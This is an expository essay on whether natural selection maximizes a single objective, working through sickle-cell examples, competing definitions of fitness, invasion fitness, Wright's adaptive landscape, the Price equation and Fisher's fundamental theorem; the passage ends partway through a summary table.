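# Does Natural Selection Optimize a Single Objective?

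## What would it mean for natural selection to have an objective?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution to later generations its fitness (exact definitions differ), and many describe selection as maximizing it. Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings, mostly take this description for granted. Population geneticists, who work out mathematically how the genetic makeup of populations changes, mostly deny that selection maximizes anything as a general rule. Writers on AI have also taken up the description. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats fitness as evolution's "outer loss function" and calls it "very exact, very simple". A loss function is the number that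 an AI training procedure is designed to lower.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016) quotes biologists from both camps. Davies, Krebs and West (2012) write in their standard textbook that "Individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness." The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards wrote in 2007 that it is "misleading in general" to describe evolution naively as a process that tends to increase fitness, and that "hill-climbing metaphors are too crude to encompass the complexities of Mendelian segregation", the way parents pass on their genes. Birch thinks both camps have reason to worry. If Edwards is right, ecologists have built whole research programmes on an unjustified assumption that may be false. But if nothing is being maximized, it is less clear why changes in gene frequency so regularly produce well-adapted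 organisms.

Part of the trouble is that the two camps often mean different things by "maximize". Seeing the difference takes a little genetics.

### Alleles, genotypes and a worked example

A locus is a place in the genome, and alleles are the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy it. Humans, like most animals, carry two copies of nearly every locus, one from each parent. An individual's two alleles at a locus are its genotype there. A homozygote has two identical alleles at the locus, and a heterozygote has two different ones. The resulting traits, such as height or disease resistance, make up the phenotype.

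Alleles pass intact from parent to child, which was not obvious in Darwin's time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* recounts Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection that if offspring blended their parents' traits, a sexually reproducing population would become uniform within a few generations, long before selection could build anything complex. Discrete inheritance removes the objection because a rare allele can persist in a population for a long time without dilution.

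At each locus, a parent passes on one of its two alleles, normally with even odds. Before that, the paired chromosomes exchange stretches in a process called recombination, so alleles at different loci reach the child in new combinations. A genotype therefore lasts one lifetime, while its alleles can last for thousands of generations. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *One-Locus Models of Selection* illustrates this with a quoted passage saying that Socrates' genes may still be around, but nobody has his genotype.

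Biologists describe evolution as change in allele frequencies. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies at a locus in a population. Selection changes these frequencies when carriers of one allele survive or reproduce better than carriers of another. Drift changes them by chance, because in any finite population some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others. Mutation supplies new alleles. A clear case of selection is the allele that lets adults digest the lactose in milk. It is absent from Central European DNA more than 5,000 years old, and its frequency is now above 70% in many European populations.

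The milk allele simply became more common. Sickle-cell anaemia is a more instructive case, and the rest of this section uses it. Call the ordinary allele A and the sickle-cell allele S. In regions with a lot of malaria, people with AS resist the disease, people with AA do not, and people with SS suffer from anaemia. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that every AS child survives to breed, along with 80% of AA children and 20% of SS children, that adults mate at random, and that the two alleles start out equally common.

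Of 100 newborns, on average 25 are AA, 50 are AS and 25 are SS. Of these, 20 AA, 50 AS and 5 SS survive, 75 in all, so the population's mean fitness (here, the average chance of surviving to breed) is 0.75. The 75 adults carry 150 alleles, of which 60 are S (50 from the AS adults and 10 from the SS adults), so the frequency of S is now 60/150, or 0.40. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

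| Generation | Frequency of S | Newborns with the best phenotype (AS) | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 48.0% | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 44.9% | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.302 | 42.1% | 0.830 |
| Where change stops | 0.200 | 32.0% | 0.840 |

The decline in S slows and stops at a frequency of 0.20. There, the average S copy and the average A copy both have a fitness of 0.84, so their frequencies stay the same. If S had started out rarer than 0.20, it would have risen to the same frequency.

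Heterozygotes can also be much fitter than both homozygotes in nature. LibreTexts reports an experiment in which researchers crossed marine sticklebacks carrying two alleles of a gene for armour plates and released the offspring into four freshwater ponds. Heterozygotes rose from 23% of the juveniles to 53% of the adults, while fish with two copies of the full-armour allele fell from 55% to 21%.

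### What "optimizes" can mean

When people say that a process optimizes something, they sometimes mean that a quantity rises over time, as mean fitness does in the table. But a quantity can rise at every step and still level off below its maximum.

People can also mean that a quantity is highest where change stops. That is a claim about resting points, and it is compatible with the process being bad at reaching them. In the sickle-cell example mean fitness has this property as well. If q is the frequency of S, the numbers above give

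mean fitness = 0.84 − (q − 0.20)²

which describes a hill with its top at q = 0.20, exactly where the population stops. Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, which he proposed in 1932, is the same picture with many loci: mean fitness as a surface over gene frequencies, and populations climbing its peaks. The picture is persuasive partly because it runs the two claims together. Birch separates them, and notes that both are provable for one locus with random mating, provided that genotypes differ only in survival and that their fitnesses do not depend on how common they are. Drop any of these conditions and the proof fails. Even where the climb does happen, it does not usually take the steepest route, a point that the philosopher Samir Okasha makes in his chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* as a reason not to liken selection to goal-directed choice.

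An ecologist who asks why a bird lays five eggs usually assumes that the bird behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and then works out which clutch size would be best. The bird need not have this aim. The claim is only that selection tends to produce organisms with the traits a fitness-maximizing agent would pick. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) expresses this idea as an optimization programme, as an economist would. The programme consists of a set of phenotypes available to the organism, limited by physics, physiology and information, and a maximand, which is a function that assigns each phenotype a number. A solution is any phenotype in the set with the highest number.

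Grafen uses this to argue that the two camps have been arguing about different things. In the adaptive landscape, the whole population's gene frequencies vary, while in the ecologist's problem, a feature of one organism varies, such as its height or how spherical its eye is. So in his view, models in which mean fitness falls don't count against ecologists, who never claimed that it rises. This seems right about what ecologists mean, but it doesn't show that their claim is true. The table already presents a difficulty for them, because the share of newborns with the best available phenotype drops from 50% to 32% as mean fitness climbs from 0.75 to 0.84.

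### Birch's four varieties of maximization

Birch combines these distinctions into four maximization claims, which he labels MAX-A to MAX-D. Each concerns either the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of individual organisms, and either what happens at equilibrium or the direction of change. He calls a population-genetic equilibrium stable if, roughly, gene frequencies stay constant and the population returns to them after a small disturbance.

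According to MAX-A, a population has reached a stable equilibrium "if and only if its mean fitness is maximized". In the sickle-cell model, the population is at a stable equilibrium when the S allele has a frequency of 0.20, and moving that frequency in either direction lowers mean fitness. Because of the "if and only if", MAX-A is false if any stable equilibrium is not at a peak in mean fitness, or if any such peak is not a stable equilibrium.

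According to MAX-B, natural selection will reliably drive a population that is not in population-genetic equilibrium towards greater mean fitness, even if other factors keep it from reaching a maximum. The rise from 0.75 to 0.80 to 0.82 is an example. Some theorists would not call this a maximization principle, since it describes the direction of change without implying that the population will reach a maximum.

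Under MAX-C, a population has reached a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that gives it the highest individual fitness, out of those feasible for it. Birch's companion chapter, *Fitness Maximization* (2017), adds "or inclusive fitness", which also counts effects on relatives. Applied to clutch size, MAX-C means that a population stops changing if and only if every bird lays the clutch that is best for it, given what its body and territory allow. Davies and colleagues describe field experiments on clutch size as evidence that individuals tend to maximize their lifetime reproductive success. When the best choice depends on what others do, MAX-C requires only that each organism do as well as it can given the others' behaviour, so a population can satisfy it while doing badly on average.

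MAX-D is the individual-level claim about change. Under MAX-D, natural selection will reliably drive a population that is not in population-genetic equilibrium towards a point at which every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its individual fitness within the feasible set, even if something else stops the population from getting there. The clearest examples come from models in which each individual carries one copy of each gene, so there are no heterozygotes. LibreTexts applies such a model to an immunodeficiency virus in a macaque that received an antiviral drug from week 12. A mutation for drug resistance went from undetectable in week 13 to universal by week 20.

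None of the four entails any of the others. The sickle-cell model satisfies MAX-A and MAX-B. It violates MAX-C because two thirds of newborns have an inferior phenotype at equilibrium, and MAX-D because selection moved the population away from universal malaria resistance. In this case, the claim that selection "maximizes fitness" is true of the population's average fitness but not of the individual organisms.

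Defenders of MAX-C can reply by considering a longer timescale. A mutant allele that gave malaria resistance without causing anaemia in homozygotes could invade the sickle-cell population, so the equilibrium at 0.20 is stable only until such a mutant appears. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic detail, before a final stop where phenotypes are the best responses to one another. MAX-C may well hold at the final stop. Whether real populations get there depends on whether the right mutations occur and whether the environment stays the same for long enough, which Birch regards as an empirical question that no theorem can settle. The reply also weakens the slogan, because it attributes to mutation some of what ecologists had credited to selection.

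### Single, plural and ill-defined objectives

Natural selection has an objective if there is some quantity that selection reliably raises, that is at its highest where change stops, or that organisms act as if to maximize. A biologist must also be able to specify the quantity before seeing which alleles spread. Otherwise the claim is empty, since anyone can define fitness as whatever the successful alleles had more of. Grafen makes a related point about the Price equation, an exact formula for the change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. He writes that its statements, taken alone, have "the arid character of accounting identities".

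Natural selection has a single objective if one such quantity fits every case. In the sickle-cell model, mean fitness is a single objective, but only in the two senses that concern populations.

Natural selection has more than one objective if different quantities fit different parts of the process and those quantities conflict. For example, some alleles pass to more than half of a carrier's offspring while damaging the carrier's health. The number of copies of the allele goes up, and the fitness of the organisms that carry it goes down. Both quantities are well defined and measurable, but there is no common scale on which selection trades one against the other.

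The objective is ill-defined if there is no quantity that selection always increases. Birch mentions populations that behave like rock-paper-scissors, in which a second type displaces the first, a third displaces the second, and the first then displaces the third. No quantity that depends only on the makeup of the population can rise at every step of such a cycle, because it must return to its old value when the population returns to its original makeup.

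Natural selection could have an objective even if populations fail to reach it. Grafen values the optimization programme partly because it lets a biologist state the problem without claiming that any population has solved it. Drift, a shortage of useful mutations or a genetic system that hinders adaptation can keep a population from reaching a well-defined maximum, so badly designed organisms are weak evidence that the objective is plural or ill-defined.

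Theorists continue to propose candidates for a single objective. In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt and colleagues (2025) argue that selection in the long run maximizes the mutual information between a population's structure and the statistics of its environment. This quantity measures how much the mix of types in the population reveals about the conditions it lives in. They present this as the governing principle of natural selection, but it is a claim about populations over many generations, so even if it is correct, it does not settle whether each bird lays the clutch that is best for it.

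## Is there one measure of fitness?

Biologists who say that selection maximizes fitness need to say which fitness they mean. They use the word for several quantities that agree in simple models but rank types differently in others. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues trace much of this variety to modellers using "fitness" both for what they assume about short-term survival and reproduction, such as an average number of surviving offspring, and for the long-term results they work out from those assumptions, such as whether a mutant will spread.

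### Offspring, shares and gene copies

Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring that an individual leaves over one life cycle. J. B. S. Haldane used it in 1927 to calculate how often a new beneficial mutation survives its first few generations, when a few deaths could eliminate it. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual leaves one offspring on average, while a mutant with an advantage of s leaves 1 + s. If offspring numbers vary by pure chance (a Poisson distribution), the mutant lineage escapes extinction with a probability of about 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time.

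A mutation's chance of establishing itself also depends on the variance in offspring number, so even here the mutation with more expected offspring isn't always likelier to succeed. Smith and colleagues give the more general formula as 2s/σ², where σ² is that variance, which is about 1 in Haldane's case. A mutation with a 2% advantage and a variance of 4 has a 1% chance of establishing itself, half the chance of a mutation with a 1% advantage and a variance of 1.

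Absolute fitness also can't stay constant for long, because a type that always left more than one surviving offspring would grow without limit. Population geneticists therefore usually work with relative fitness, which compares a type with a reference such as the ordinary type. If a type makes up a share p of an asexual population, its expected share in the next generation is

p × (fitness of the type) / (mean fitness of the population)

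Only ratios matter in this formula. A type that leaves four offspring while its rival leaves two has the same relative fitness as a type that leaves one while its rival leaves an average of half. The first population grows, while the second shrinks until only the fitter type is left. Relative fitness is therefore useful for predicting each type's share of a population, but not for comparing populations or judging whether one will grow.

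In sexual species, an allele also has a fitness, which is the average fitness of the individuals its copies are in. In the sickle-cell example, which allele is fitter depends on how common each one is, even though the fitness of each genotype stays the same. AS individuals always survive best. When half of all copies are S, the average S copy has a fitness of 0.6 and the average A copy 0.9, so A spreads. When only a tenth are S, most S copies are in healthy AS individuals, and the averages are 0.92 for S and 0.82 for A, so S spreads.

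### Growth rate against lifetime reproduction

When generations overlap, the timing of reproduction matters, and ecologists use two measures that treat it differently. R0 is the expected number of daughters a newborn female will have over her lifetime, regardless of when she has them. The growth rate r (also called the Malthusian parameter) is the exponential rate at which a type multiplies per unit of time.

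Suppose that early breeders have two daughters at age one and then die, while late breeders have three daughters at age two and then die. With no other deaths, R0 is 2 for early breeders and 3 for late breeders. But early breeders double every year, whereas late breeders triple every two years, a factor of about 1.73 per year. After six years, one newborn early breeder has 64 living descendants and one newborn late breeder has 27.

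No population grows forever, and which type wins depends on how crowding reduces survival. If crowding kills the same share of newborns in both types, late breeders win. When half of newborns survive, early breeders only replace themselves, while late breeders still leave 1.5 surviving daughters each and keep increasing. Late breeders stop increasing when newborn survival falls to one third, and by then early breeders leave only two thirds of a daughter each. If crowding instead cuts everyone's survival by the same proportion in every year of life, early breeders win, because late breeders face that cut twice before they reproduce.

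| Conditions | Early breeders: growth per year | Late breeders: growth per year | Faster type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowding | ×2.00 | ×1.73 | Early |
| One third of newborns survive | ×0.67 | ×1.00 | Late |
| Half of each age group survives each year | ×1.00 | ×0.87 | Early |

Neither r nor R0 is the better measure in general. When both are measured without crowding, R0 predicts the winner in the second row and r predicts it in the third.

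A type's r can also increase while its R0 stays the same. Smith and colleagues consider organisms that give birth at a rate b and die at a rate d, so each leaves b/d offspring in its lifetime and the lineage grows at a rate b − d. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, an organism leaves two offspring and r is 0.1. If both rates double, it still leaves two offspring, but r is 0.2. After a disaster that kills much of a population, selection favours the faster type because it refills the space sooner.

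### Good years and bad years

Suppose a steady type always leaves two offspring per year, while a volatile type leaves four in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely and, for simplicity, all parents die each year. The volatile type has the higher expected number of offspring, (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25. But the size of a lineage after many years is the product of its yearly growth factors, so its typical growth depends on the geometric mean, which for the volatile type is √(4 × 0.5), or about 1.41. After five good years and five bad ones, a steady individual has 1,024 descendants and a volatile one has 32 on average.

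The arithmetic mean correctly shows that the volatile type has more descendants when averaged over every possible sequence of ten years, about 3,325. Almost a third of that average comes from a single sequence, ten good years in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and would yield over a million descendants. The volatile type finishes ahead only if at least seven of the ten years are good, which happens about 17% of the time. Over longer periods, its chance of being ahead shrinks towards zero.

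All this assumes that a bad year is bad for every volatile individual at once. If each individual's luck were independent, about half of a large volatile population would do well every year, and the population would grow by a factor of close to 2.25. Each individual has the same prospects in both cases, but in the first its relatives have the same luck it does.

Biologists call it bet-hedging when a type gives up some average success in return for less variation. Smith and colleagues use the example of an annual plant whose seeds can germinate or wait in the soil. In a simplified version, good years and droughts are equally likely, each germinating seed produces six new seeds in a good year and none in a drought, and waiting seeds never die. If all the seeds germinate, the average yearly growth factor is 3, the highest possible, but the first drought kills the lineage. If 40% germinate, the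 lineage grows by a factor of 3 in good years and 0.6 in droughts, a geometric mean of about 1.34, the highest that any fixed germination rate can achieve.

### The propensity view and its critics

Philosophers came to the definition of fitness through a different problem. If the fittest organisms are those that leave the most offspring, then "survival of the fittest" means the survival of those that survive, which explains nothing. In the late 1970s, Robert Brandon, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in a separate paper, proposed that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring in a given environment. An organism can be fit and still die childless, just as a fair coin has a propensity to land heads half the time even if it lands tails on every toss. *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* (Kimbrough 1980) gives the example of identical twins,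 one of whom is struck by lightning. Biologists attribute the difference in their number of offspring to chance, since selection does not favor either twin.

The usual way to turn this propensity into a number is to multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add up the results. This is the arithmetic mean again, so the volatile type is a problem here too. Sober's *Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) discusses another difficulty, which is that the measure covers only one generation. An animal that leaves ten sterile offspring scores higher than one that leaves two fertile ones, but it will have no grandchildren. By 1989, Beatty and Mills (by then publishing as Susan Finsen) had become critics of their own proposal. Millstein's *Probability in Biology* defends the propensity view by letting the biologist specify the number of generations and by keeping the whole distribution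 of possible outcomes instead of only its mean. This answers the objection about grandchildren but leaves open how to rank two distributions when neither is better in every respect.

In *The Confusions of Fitness*, André Ariew and Richard Lewontin (2004) conclude that no single formula, applied to an organism's properties and environment, predicts in every case whether its type will increase relative to others. The expected number of offspring predicts this if generations are separate and conditions are constant. If generations overlap, biologists also need to know the parent's age at each birth and whether the population is growing. If conditions vary, they need to know how much the number of offspring varies. Ariew and Lewontin also conclude that Darwin's idea of fit between an organism and its surroundings is a different concept from the geneticist's numbers.

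Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, draw a similar distinction. Vernacular fitness is an organism's overall competitive advantage from its heritable traits, such as good eyesight. Predictive fitness is the expected rate of increase of a gene, trait or organism relative to others. Matthen and Ariew compare it to the expected return on an investment, which is an advance estimate of the investment's growth and so can't cause that growth. If they are right, this is a problem for the view that fitness is selection's objective. Vernacular fitness helps to explain why a type spreads, but it has no scale on which it could be maximized. Predictive fitness does have a scale, but the claim that types with higher predictive fitness tend to spread is nearly true by definition.

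Abrams (2008) argues in *The Unity of Fitness* that a single mathematical definition in terms of probabilities covers the cases that seemed to need separate formulas, provided that each comparison of fitness specifies an evolutionary effect that the differences help to cause. In the example of early and late breeders, the habitat is empty now but will later be crowded for newborns. Early breeders are fitter if the effect is which type will be more common after six years of free growth, while late breeders are fitter if it is which type will persist once the habitat is full. Both answers are objective, and they don't contradict each other because they concern different effects.

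This seems a good reply to the charge that fitness is hopelessly confused. It is a much weaker defence of a single objective, because the biologist chooses the effect and the period of time. Nothing in the process of selection makes six years or sixty the right period.

### Invasion fitness

The strongest candidate for a general measure comes from evolutionary ecology. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, propose a "master fitness concept", the average exponential rate at which a type would grow in a given environment. They write it as ρ(X, E), where X is the type's traits and E is the environment, including the density and types of the other members of its species. Biologists usually call this rate invasion fitness when the type is a rare mutant and the environment is the one created by an established population, the residents. A mutant with a positive rate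 can spread, and one with a negative rate dies out.

Most of the measures above are special cases of ρ. In a constant environment, ρ is r. R0 is above 1 exactly when r is positive, so a biologist can use either to tell whether a mutant can invade, provided they calculate it under the conditions that the residents create. Where conditions vary and generations are separate, ρ is the logarithm of the geometric mean. ρ also works for species with complicated life histories, whereas *Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) points out that the population geneticists' concept is closely tied to models with non-overlapping generations.

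Textbooks sometimes say both that selection maximizes R0 and that R0 must equal 1. Writing R0 as a function of the environment shows that these statements are compatible. The first applies to comparisons between types in one fixed environment, and the second applies to residents in the environment they have filled. For example, when late breeders are the residents and a third of newborns survive, a late breeder's R0 is 1 and an early breeder's is 2/3.

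The unification has limits, several of which Metz and colleagues state. The mutant must be rare and the resident population large, so that the mutant doesn't affect its surroundings at first. If individuals interact with only a few lasting neighbours, inclusive fitness can sometimes be used instead, but Metz and colleagues concede that the concept of fitness cannot be extended to every case. Invasion fitness also doesn't give the probability that a single mutant survives its early generations. Smith and colleagues find that the choice between invasion probability and expected growth rate can change conclusions about bet-hedging.

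An allele with a positive rate also may not replace its rival, even though it spreads at first. In a population without the sickle-cell allele, a rare S copy occurs in an AS individual, whose survival is 1 against the residents' 0.8, so S at first increases by 25% per generation. An allele that eventually replaced its rival could start at the same rate, but S stops at a frequency of 0.20. Metz and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that any mutation needed to get around the genetic obstacle will eventually occur, much as in Hammerstein's streetcar theory. Smith and colleagues propose a further measure for balancing selection, which keeps several alleles in a population.

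Invasion fitness comes close to a general definition of fitness, at least for rare mutants in large populations, but selection doesn't maximize it. A resident type at equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks on average, so its invasion fitness in its own environment is always zero. The early breeders and the late breeders that displaced them each had an invasion fitness of zero as residents.

### When does a single score decide the outcome?

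A maximand would have to be something else, a score that depends on a type's traits alone and that evolution pushes as high as it can. Metz and colleagues call such a score an optimization principle if it picks out the eventual winner whichever set of traits happens to be available. They prove that one exists if and only if there are two functions, a score ψ for traits and a score φ for environments, such that

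ρ(X, E) is positive, zero or negative exactly when ψ(X) + φ(E) is

In other words, everything about the traits that affects whether a type can grow must reduce to one number, and everything about the environment that affects it must reduce to another. The early and late breeders meet this condition when crowding kills only newborns. ψ is then the logarithm of R0 without crowding, and φ is the logarithm of newborn survival.

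Such a score is clearly enough for an optimization principle to exist. It is also necessary, though this is less obvious. For the principle to give the right winner for every pair of types, the type with the higher score must be able to invade the one with the lower score, and not the reverse. We can therefore place the environment that each resident creates on the same scale as the types, at the resident's own score. Types with higher scores can grow in that environment, and types with lower scores decline.

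As higher-scoring types take over, the mark rises, meaning life gets harder. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimization or *Verelendungs* principle, after the German word for impoverishment, and show that every optimization principle has a corresponding one. In the example, newborn survival falls from one half under the early breeders to one third under the late breeders.

The condition fails if crowding can do harm in two independent ways. Suppose early breeders crowd their nurseries, so that half of newborns die, while late breeders spread a disease that lets only 58% of each age group survive each year. Among resident early breeders, a late breeder leaves 1.5 surviving daughters, so late breeders invade. Among resident late breeders, an early breeder leaves about 1.16 (2 × 0.58), so early breeders invade. Because each type can invade the other, the two will tend to coexist, and no single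 score can predict both invasions.

Even when evolution maximizes some quantity, which quantity it is depends on where crowding acts. Metz and colleagues model a species whose females produce more offspring the longer they take to mature, and they compare six ways crowding could affect it. Their formulas give the following results when the uncrowded death rate is 0.25 for both juveniles and adults. If crowding reduces births or kills only adults, evolution maximizes R0, and the best uncrowded juvenile period is 5 time units. If crowding raises everyone's death rate equally, evolution maximizes r, and the best period is about 3.1. If crowding kills only juveniles, evolution maximizes a third quantity, and the best period is about 2.4. R0 fails when crowding kills only juveniles because, unlike the newborns in the earlier example, these juveniles remain exposed to crowding for as long as they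 delay maturing. An ecologist therefore could not predict which juvenile period selection would favour from the animal's physiology alone, without knowing how crowding affects it.

How often real species meet the condition is an open question. Metz and colleagues could not say which classes of biological mechanism satisfy it. They suspect that optimization principles are common in published models mainly because modellers, knowingly or not, build the models that way. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) report that recent work has shown that evolution rarely optimizes ecological systems, because a type's success usually depends on which other types are present.

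## Does selection always raise average fitness?

Metz and colleagues looked for a score that belongs to a type, but population geneticists have more often asked about mean fitness. Mean fitness can fall under selection, even in a model with only two loci. Many biologists have believed that selection always raises it, largely because of two ideas from the early 1930s, Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape and R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Selection does move populations uphill on Wright's landscape in the simplest genetic models, and Fisher's theorem is exactly true on a modern reading, but neither guarantees that mean fitness always rises.

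### Wright's landscape

For one locus with two alleles, Wright, an American geneticist, had an equation for how selection moves a population across his landscape, a map of gene frequencies on which mean fitness is the height of the ground. If q is the frequency of one allele and w̄ is mean fitness, then over one generation

Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2w̄] × (slope of w̄ at q)

The part in brackets is never negative, so the allele becomes more common when its spread would raise average fitness and rarer when its spread would lower it. In the sickle-cell example with survival rates of 0.8, 1 and 0.2, w̄ is 0.75 and its slope is −0.6 when half of all copies are S. The equation gives a change of (0.25/1.5) × (−0.6) = −0.1, which matches the drop in the frequency of S from 0.50 to 0.40 in the first generation. Lecture notes from Texas Tech University derive this movement toward higher average fitness for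 one locus with constant fitnesses.

Fitnesses of 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS are closer to field data than those survival rates. The University of Washington's *Population Genetics (Genome 562) Winter Quarter 2019 HW2* (2019), a set of worked answers for students, estimates them from Cavalli-Sforza and Bodmer's count of haemoglobin genotypes in 32,898 Africans. It divides the number of adults with each genotype by the number expected from the allele frequencies if everyone survived equally well. There were 5,482 AS adults against an expected 4,967, but only 67 SS adults against an expected 307. Scaling the ratios so that AS has a fitness of 1 gives about 0.90 for AA and 0.20 for SS.

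With the rounded values, mean fitness is

w̄ = 0.911 − 0.9(q − 0.111)²

so the hill has its top where one copy in nine is S. Biologists call this situation heterozygote advantage. The frequency at the top is the disadvantage of AA divided by the sum of both homozygotes' disadvantages, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8).

Even when average fitness is at its peak, some children have poor odds of survival. Of 1,000 newborns, about 790 are AA, 198 are AS and 12 are SS. About 79 of the AA children and 10 of the SS children die, 89 in total. Without the S allele, 100 would die. The S allele therefore prevents a net 11 deaths per 1,000 newborns, but children with two copies have a one in five chance of surviving.

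A population could also have a higher mean fitness than it has at the top of the hill. If everyone were AS, mean fitness would be 1. But a quarter of their children would be AA and a quarter SS, so the next generation's mean fitness would be 0.775. Birch discusses a population like this, in which every organism has the best possible phenotype but the population is highly unstable. Wright's hill covers only populations with the genotype proportions that random mating produces, so even with one locus, mean fitness can fall when a population starts with other proportions.

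Selection can also leave a population at the lower of two peaks in average fitness. The African count includes a third allele, C, which also protects against malaria. CC adults had the highest fitness, 1.44 on the unscaled figures, but AC adults had a fitness of 0.982, slightly below the 0.991 of AA. A new C allele nearly always occurs in an AC individual, so selection removes it. In a population with only A and C, the C allele would have to reach about 2% by chance before selection raised it to 100%. C also can't spread from low frequency when A and S are at equilibrium, because its carriers would have an average fitness of 0.96, below the population mean of 1.01.

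Wright thought that populations got past such obstacles through chance. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2011) explains that Wright developed the landscape to support his "shifting balance" theory, in which random drift carries a small, partly isolated population down from its peak and across a valley, and selection then pushes it up a higher peak nearby. Fisher disagreed. In 1950 he and E. B. Ford reported that gene frequencies in a wild population changed more from year to year than chance sampling could explain. They concluded that fluctuating selection could change gene frequencies in large populations too, so there was no special need for small ones.

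The C allele may not face a valley. *Resistance to malaria in humans* reports a sample from Burkina Faso in which AC has a fitness of 0.94 and AA has 0.86. With these values, C would invade and eventually replace the other alleles. The valley in the older data depends on a difference of less than one percentage point between AA and AC, so it could easily be a measurement error or specific to certain regions.

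### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, helps explain why mean fitness rises in some cases and not in others. It describes how the average of any trait changes from parents to offspring. Suppose parent i has a trait value zᵢ, such as its height, and leaves wᵢ offspring, whose average value differs from zᵢ by Δzᵢ. In a sexual species, each child counts as half an offspring for each parent.

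Write E for an average over all parents, so that z̄ = E(z) and w̄ = E(w). Parents with more offspring count for more in the next generation's average, which is therefore

z̄′ = E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄

Multiplying both sides by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ gives

w̄Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] + E(wΔz)

The part in square brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is how statisticians define covariance. So

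w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Cov(w, z), the selection term, is positive if taller parents tend to leave more offspring. E(wΔz), the transmission term, is the average difference in height between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. If taller parents have more children but children are on average shorter than their parents, the two terms have opposite signs.

The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

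w̄Δw̄ = Var(w) + E(wΔw)

Suppose a population has two equally common asexual types, one that leaves one offspring and one that leaves two. Mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Offspring have the same fitness as their parents, so the transmission term is zero and mean fitness should rise by the variance divided by the mean, 0.25/1.5, or 0.167. A hundred parents of each type leave 100 and 200 offspring, and the average fitness of those 300 is (100 × 1 + 200 × 2)/300 = 1.667, which is 0.167 above the parents' mean.

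A variance can't be negative, so in this model mean fitness rises until only the fitter type is left. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) proves the equivalent result for asexual types that reproduce continuously, where mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. The proof assumes an infinite population, constant fitnesses and no mutation.

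The transmission term matters as soon as any of this changes. Suppose the population grows and crowding cuts each type's number of offspring by a tenth, to 0.9 and 1.8. The variance among the parents is still 0.25, but the transmission term is −0.25, so mean fitness stays at 1.5 even though the fitter type spreads exactly as before.

In sexual species, the transmission term isn't zero even when conditions are constant. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, newborns differ in fitness, with a variance of about 0.008. In every generation, selection raises the average genotype fitness from 0.911 among newborns to 0.920 among survivors. But AS parents pass on single alleles, not the combination, so the average among the next generation's newborns is back at 0.911. To measure how much of the variance in fitness selection can use, we need to find the part that alleles carry from parents to children.

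### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, isolated this part using what he called the average effect of an allele. Informally, it is how much fitness would change on average if we swapped one copy of an allele for another in individuals picked at random. In the sickle-cell example, if half of all copies are S, changing an A to an S turns AA into AS half of the time, which raises fitness by 0.1. The other half of the time it turns AS into SS, which lowers fitness by 0.8. The average effect is therefore −0.35.

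Adding up average effects gives the best prediction of fitness that assigns a fixed value to each allele. Here the prediction is 1.125 for AA, 0.775 for AS and 0.425 for SS. These predictions describe individuals poorly, since AS is the fittest genotype, but they capture what a parent's alleles contribute to an average child. Their variance, called the additive genetic variance, is 0.061.

According to Fisher's theorem, published in 1930, the rate of increase in fitness at any moment equals the additive genetic variance in fitness at that moment. In populations with separate generations, the increase per generation is this variance divided by mean fitness, so a variance of 0.061 and a mean fitness of 0.775 give an increase of 0.079.

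For about forty years, nearly everyone took the theorem to be about mean fitness, implying that mean fitness never falls. On that reading, the theorem is wrong in general. In this example, the frequency of S drops from 0.50 to 0.387 and mean fitness rises from 0.775 to 0.843, an increase of 0.068, which is less than the theorem would predict. In other models, mean fitness falls. Commentators therefore treated the theorem as an approximation that required random mating, genes that act independently and constant fitnesses. This interpretation was always awkward, because Fisher insisted that the theorem was exact, and Birch points out that Fisher constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

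In 1972 Price proposed a reading that fits both facts, and Warren Ewens gave a full proof in 1989. On this reading, the theorem covers only a partial change in mean fitness, the change that would occur if gene frequencies changed as they did but every average effect stayed the same. In the example, that is 2 × (−0.113) × (−0.35) = 0.079, as the theorem requires, with the 2 included because everyone has two alleles. The missing 0.011 arises because the average effect of S improves from −0.35 to −0.25 as S becomes rarer and fewer of its copies are in SS individuals. Fisher assigned all such changes to the "environment", which for him included other genes as well as the climate and competitors.

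This split can be made for every example so far:

| Population | Partial change in Fisher's theorem | Change in the "environment" | Total change in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two asexual types | +0.167 | 0 | +0.167 |
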